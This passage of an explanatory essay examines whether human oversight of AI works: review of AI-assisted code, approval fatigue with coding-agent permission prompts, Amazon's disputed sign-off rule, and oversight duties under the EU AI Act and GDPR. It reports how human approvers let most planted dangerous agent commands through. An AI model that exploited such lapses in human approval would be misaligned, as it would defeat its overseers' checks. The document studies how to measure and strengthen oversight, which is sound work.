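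Evidence from other organisations is mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, in which people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although they merged faster. More comments may mean that reviewers looked more carefully or that the code had more problems.

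### A reviewer with two hours a day

The extra work could weaken review by leaving less time for each change. Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes a day, which allows 12 minutes each for ten changes but only four minutes each for 30. Suppose also that a careful reading takes ten minutes and catches 60% of faulty changes, while a reviewer who approves changes unread catches none.

With ten changes a day, the reviewer can read them all, and the wrong-acceptance rate, m, is 40%. With 30, the reviewer can read 12 carefully and has to approve the other 18 unread. The reviewer then catches only 24% of the faulty changes, so m rises to 76%. If one change in ten is faulty, tripling the number of changes increases missed faults nearly sixfold, from 0.4 to about 2.3 a day.

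The median reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and given little of it to the additional changes. But a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully.

Nobody measured m at the company, and the example depends on invented detection rates. A good reviewer would also choose which changes to read. If the 12 most suspicious changes contained 80% of the faulty ones, m would be 52% instead of 76%. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the rest.

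The flat revert rate doesn't show whether reviewers miss a larger share of faults, because AI may also have changed how often the code was faulty. In the example with ten changes a day, 4% of all changes go through with a fault. With 30 changes a day and m at 76%, 4% still go through with a fault if the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to about 5.3%. If the team later reverts a quarter of the changes with missed faults, the revert rate is 1% in both cases, even though reviewers miss nearly twice as large a share of the faults in the second.

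The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and a manager might fairly say that customers care how many faults reach them, not which part of the process prevents them. But teams only revert changes that they know are causing trouble. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may become expensive only when someone has to change it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

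The merge rate is even less informative. The researchers call it essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. If reviewers had started approving everything, we might expect the rate to rise, but developers may also have abandoned more of their own AI-written attempts, which would lower it. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes without a human reviewer, so a merge no longer meant that a person had agreed to the change.

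### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before doing something that could cause damage. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It called the problem "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%.

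Like the 95% acceptance rate among Spanish police, this figure does not show that anyone was careless, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, many may have wanted a different plan rather than found a danger in the one they rejected.

Anthropic also measured m directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, so m was about 86%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

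Auto mode, in which software decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught nearly 14% of all the commands, but only six of the 116 that the software missed, or about 5%. If the two checks had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding a human approver after the software would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

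These results favour a product that Anthropic was promoting. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm a project they cared about. Programmers might look harder at commands that could delete their own work. Even so, the experiment shows that a permission prompt may give little protection when nearly every previous one was harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

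### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several failures, one of which left some customers unable to check out or see prices. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats this report and includes Amazon's denial that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

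Other reports describe extra checks on important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes.

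According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting a "user error" spread further than it should have. But the engineer still relied too much on the tool, and the tool was one of the causes.

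Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes could help if they have information that the tool and the junior engineer lack, for example that a wiki is out of date. But it would also give more work to a small group. If each of them had two hours a day to read 30 changes, they could miss most of the faults even though every approval came from a senior engineer.

### Checks that need less human attention

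Software can look up every citation in a filing and flag those that don't exist. Charlotin has developed such a checker. Unlike the three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*, this check relies on a database of real decisions rather than a language model's output. Software can also check whether a quotation appears in a decision. It is less reliable at judging whether a brief describes a decision fairly, so lawyers could spend the time they save reading the cases that matter most to their argument.

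Courts could run the check when they receive a filing, which would also catch errors by people without lawyers. Some rules still leave the task to the person filing. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 rule change that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule clarifies the duty, but the check still takes as long.

In software, automated tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. They can catch faults that a reviewer would miss, for example because of fatigue. But if the expected result is wrong, faulty code can pass the test. This can happen when the same AI writes the code and the tests from a mistaken instruction, since both may contain the same mistake.

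Smaller changes are easier to read and to undo, but the median pull request at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61. Splitting a 300-line change into ten parts doesn't reduce the amount of code to review, and a reviewer who sees only one part at a time may miss a fault in how the parts work together. Smaller changes help most when the team also writes less code.

A company can instead reserve human review for risky changes. In the earlier example, the reviewer with 30 changes a day could spend the full ten minutes on each of 12 changes to payments or customer data and leave the other 18 to automated tests. This works only if the company can recognise the risky changes. Sorting changes by the damage a fault could do is safer than sorting them by the AI's confidence score, since a model can be wrong even when its score is high. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes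 may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

The company would still need to know what it was missing. It could have a second engineer carefully re-read a random sample of approved changes each month, including some that no person had reviewed. It could also plant known faults in a few changes and remove them before they reached customers, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Either method would let the company estimate m, which it can't do from signatures or a flat revert rate.

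## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a condition of selling and using certain AI systems. It tries to ensure that checks happen, whereas courts that punish lawyers for invented citations act after somebody has skipped one. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

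The oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I of the Act. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

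A harmful system can also fall outside the Act because it is too simple. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule that officials had chosen, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that halts it, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second opinion. Article 14(4) then lists five things that the overseer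 must be able to do:

| Clause | Ability | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly | Know that it handles foreign qualifications badly |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Remember that a high rank can make a weak application look strong |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the ranking |
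| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene or stop it safely | Halt automatic rejection letters |

Stopping a system safely can take more than a button, since freezing every control is what made the chemical reactor in Leveson's example overheat.

The overseer must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a less dangerous system needs less oversight. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many wrong outputs may get past the overseer.

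The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because in Skitka's simulator, pairs who worked together caught no more errors than people working alone. But even separate reviewers may make the same mistake, since the software picks out faces that resemble each other and a false match is likely to look convincing to both.

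EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They need something besides the match, though not necessarily a second reviewer.

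### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

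Human overseers can lack the authority that Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to give them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A deployer of a high-risk system that treated its overseers this way would have trouble showing that they had authority or support.

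Workload is harder to challenge because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. The bank could give a trained and authorised reviewer 300 applications a day, about a minute and a half each, and argue that it had complied.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The logs could show how long a reviewer spent on each case. But people often discover a wrong decision late. Under Robodebt, people received letters about earnings from up to five years before. A job applicant who complains after a year may find that the logs no longer exist.

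### Dates, guidelines and standards

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set start dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Courts have therefore not had to decide what "effective" oversight means.

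Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but leave the duties for such systems to later guidelines. Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and which providers can use to show compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the standards still in development.

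DIN, the German standards institute, has published the draft on oversight as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, reaction time, overload, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### The clause on automation bias

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found nothing in its history that explains why it names only this one. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments and warned that people working with AI might miss chances to practise their skills, which was also Bainbridge's concern. The final text left this out and kept only the duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

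Skitka's experiments suggest that a provider would achieve little by trying to meet this duty with a paragraph in the manual, since even a lesson about automation errors reduced only commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone would not satisfy the law either. They read Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective to mean that a provider must find out whether its measures work. This reading is reasonable, but a court could take the word "aware" more literally.

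Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for placing the duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training, the working environment and what happens to employees who disagree with the software, all of which can affect how much employees rely on it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, while Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that courts could read the two articles together, so that "necessary" training and support would include measures against it. Otherwise, for example, a provider could display a warning on every screen while a bank using the software paid its reviewers by the number of files they closed.

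The clause also mentions only over-reliance. A cautious provider might therefore make its software flag so many outputs as uncertain that reviewers start rejecting correct ones. Suppose the software errs in 5% of 10,000 decisions, and reviewers accept 60% of those errors and wrongly reject 1% of the correct outputs. The final decisions then contain 395 errors. If the extra flags reduce the share of errors accepted to 40% but raise the share of correct outputs rejected to 3%, the total rises to 485, even though automation bias has fallen.

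Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes that shift power to machines. That preference makes sense if human control has value in itself, but a person wrongly denied a loan is no better off if a human made the mistake.

### Proving bias in a single decision

A rejected applicant who suspects automation bias will struggle to prove it. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 10% of sound applications with untidy paperwork when they work alone, and 40% when software wrongly recommends refusal. If the software's advice never prevents a refusal, it caused about 30 of every 40 refusals made with it. The other ten would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which applicants are in which group.

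A judge who knew these figures could still conclude that the advice probably caused any given refusal. But if officers working alone refused 25%, the advice would have caused only 15 of the 40 refusals, and the judge would have to conclude that it probably did not cause a given one. Few banks will know how often their officers would refuse without the software, because to find out they would have to make officers decide some cases without it.

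Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and look for decisions made suspiciously fast. The difficulty matters less for a regulator, which can look at many decisions or ask the provider how it tested its measures.

People sometimes disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider of hiring software treats the results as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men. Women's rate is 75% of men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider the process fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics.

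The numbers in this example are also too small to show much, since a different outcome for one woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer would need records of roughly 350 women and 350 men to reliably detect a real difference between 30% and 40%.

### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased advice from AI. The study by Gaudeul and colleagues, as summarised by the EDPS, included field experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some worked without AI recommendations, while others saw recommendations from either a system designed to mitigate bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests above fairness, whether the company had stated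 those interests or only implied them.

The professionals may still have corrected some unfair recommendations, but if they rejected fair ones just as often, their review did not separate fair advice from unfair. One possible reason is that discrimination often shows only across many decisions, and a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can't see the pattern. Another possible reason is that the professionals noticed the unfairness but thought their employer would accept it.

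The two explanations call for different remedies, and awareness of automation bias provides neither. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which a very tired person may lack) and the intention to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge. Good intentions depend largely on what the deployer rewards. A reviewer who knows that the bank wants fewer loans to a certain neighbourhood could have every ability in Article 14 and still approve the refusals.

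### Scores that count as decisions

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person consents. The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output.

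In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

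The case concerned the maker of a score, but by the same reasoning, nominal human review may not stop a decision from counting as automated. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even when an employee has real power to decide differently, if the score was decisive in practice. On that reading, a bank could train and empower its reviewers as the AI Act requires and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The EDPS similarly recommends, as good practice, that deployers treat a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

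The court did not set a threshold for "strongly", and an agreement rate can't be used as one. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score, or its staff may be reaching the same conclusion from applicants' incomes. To find out which, the lender could withhold the score from staff in randomly chosen cases, as the researchers did with the printout in Dane County.

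California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is meant to prevent nominal review in health insurance. Only a doctor or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve treatment, so human effort goes to the decisions most likely to hurt patients. But a doctor could sign hundreds of refusals a day without reading the files, and a patient would have the same trouble proving it as the rejected loan applicant.

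### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who had studied how people use risk scores, thinks that laws of this kind start from the wrong place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that people oversee them.
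2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research shows that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong advice, reject right advice and may treat different groups unequally when they do.
4. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
5. The promise still makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, and it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff, who become moral crumple zones.
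6. The institution should therefore have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review and reject the plan before the system goes into use.

The third premise describes well what often happens, but it is too strong as a claim about what people can do. The law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of the assistant's errors, and the commissioners in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the formula would have. Supporters of human review can fairly reply that many of the failures involved people who lacked the training, time or authority to do better. The EDPS recommends giving overseers all three. It also recommends showing them examples of the system's failures during training, which made participants check more in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

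Green's conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger premise, however. If oversight works under some conditions and fails under others, an institution still has to show that oversight works under its own conditions.

The fifth premise is about politics, and the evidence for it consists mostly of examples. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a company's secret risk formula in sentencing, partly because the judges kept their discretion and received written warnings about the formula's limits. Requiring oversight could also discourage the use of automated systems, because a deployer that has to pay for competent reviewers may decide that a system is not worth buying. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and meet standards for data, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. But the EDPS warns that organisations may test their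 software less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its faults.

Another reply concerns contestability, which means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. The reviewer doesn't have to spot an error among hundreds of correct outputs, because the affected person points to it and may bring new evidence. An official with authority to accept a Robodebt recipient's payslips could have cancelled a false debt that the software's output alone would not have revealed. Contestability is a good reason to keep people in the process even where they are poor monitors. But it can't replace Green's proposal, because many people never challenge a decision, and the successful appeals against Robodebt left its averaging rule in place.

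The proposal could keep a worse system in place, because it sets a strict test for new software while institutions rarely have to prove that their existing human decisions work. A small council can't run a trial like MASAI before it buys a tool, but it could start with a few hundred cases and expand only if the results were good. Green's public review also fits governments better than private banks, which have no voters to consult.

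The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux for oversight rules that do not rely on trusting the overseers. An organisation would have to justify the system in a detailed report and publish tests of its oversight. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide in groups, and people could challenge the results in court.

### How to test oversight

Laws requiring human oversight are spreading faster than methods for checking whether that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with rules similar to the AI Act's but less specific, and argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover a requirement of effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it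 in time.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A checklist would expose a bank that gives its reviewers no training, but not one whose trained reviewers miss half the errors.

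A direct test doesn't have to be very large. If an auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers let ten through, the estimate of m is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. With only ten planted errors and two missed, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%, which is too wide for the auditor to tell a good review from a poor one. The auditor must also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, because reviewers could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

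Security screeners already take such tests while they work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. An inserted threat tests the screener without making the scanner look unreliable, so Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures does not apply. A planted wrong recommendation would make hiring software look worse than it is, so the auditor should reveal it soon afterwards, and before the bank rejects a real applicant.

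Even a good test of individual reviewers could miss the discriminatory patterns discussed above. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes several layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people review results over days or weeks and can retrain the software or change the work around it. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. At the bank, the recruiter would judge each application while someone else compared the selection rates of men and women every month.

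Gaube and colleagues measure how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a better standard than the number of overrides, but it requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the oversight. Organisations can use their framework as a template for describing who does what, but completing the template does not show that the arrangement works.

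Faas and colleagues studied how people experience overseeing AI. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI graded, contribute meaningfully and have contact with colleagues.

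The researchers turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing oversight screens. The workshops recorded what people wanted, so they aren't evidence that such screens would help anyone catch more errors. But before the high-risk rules take effect, a provider could build one and test whether it helps people catch planted mistakes.
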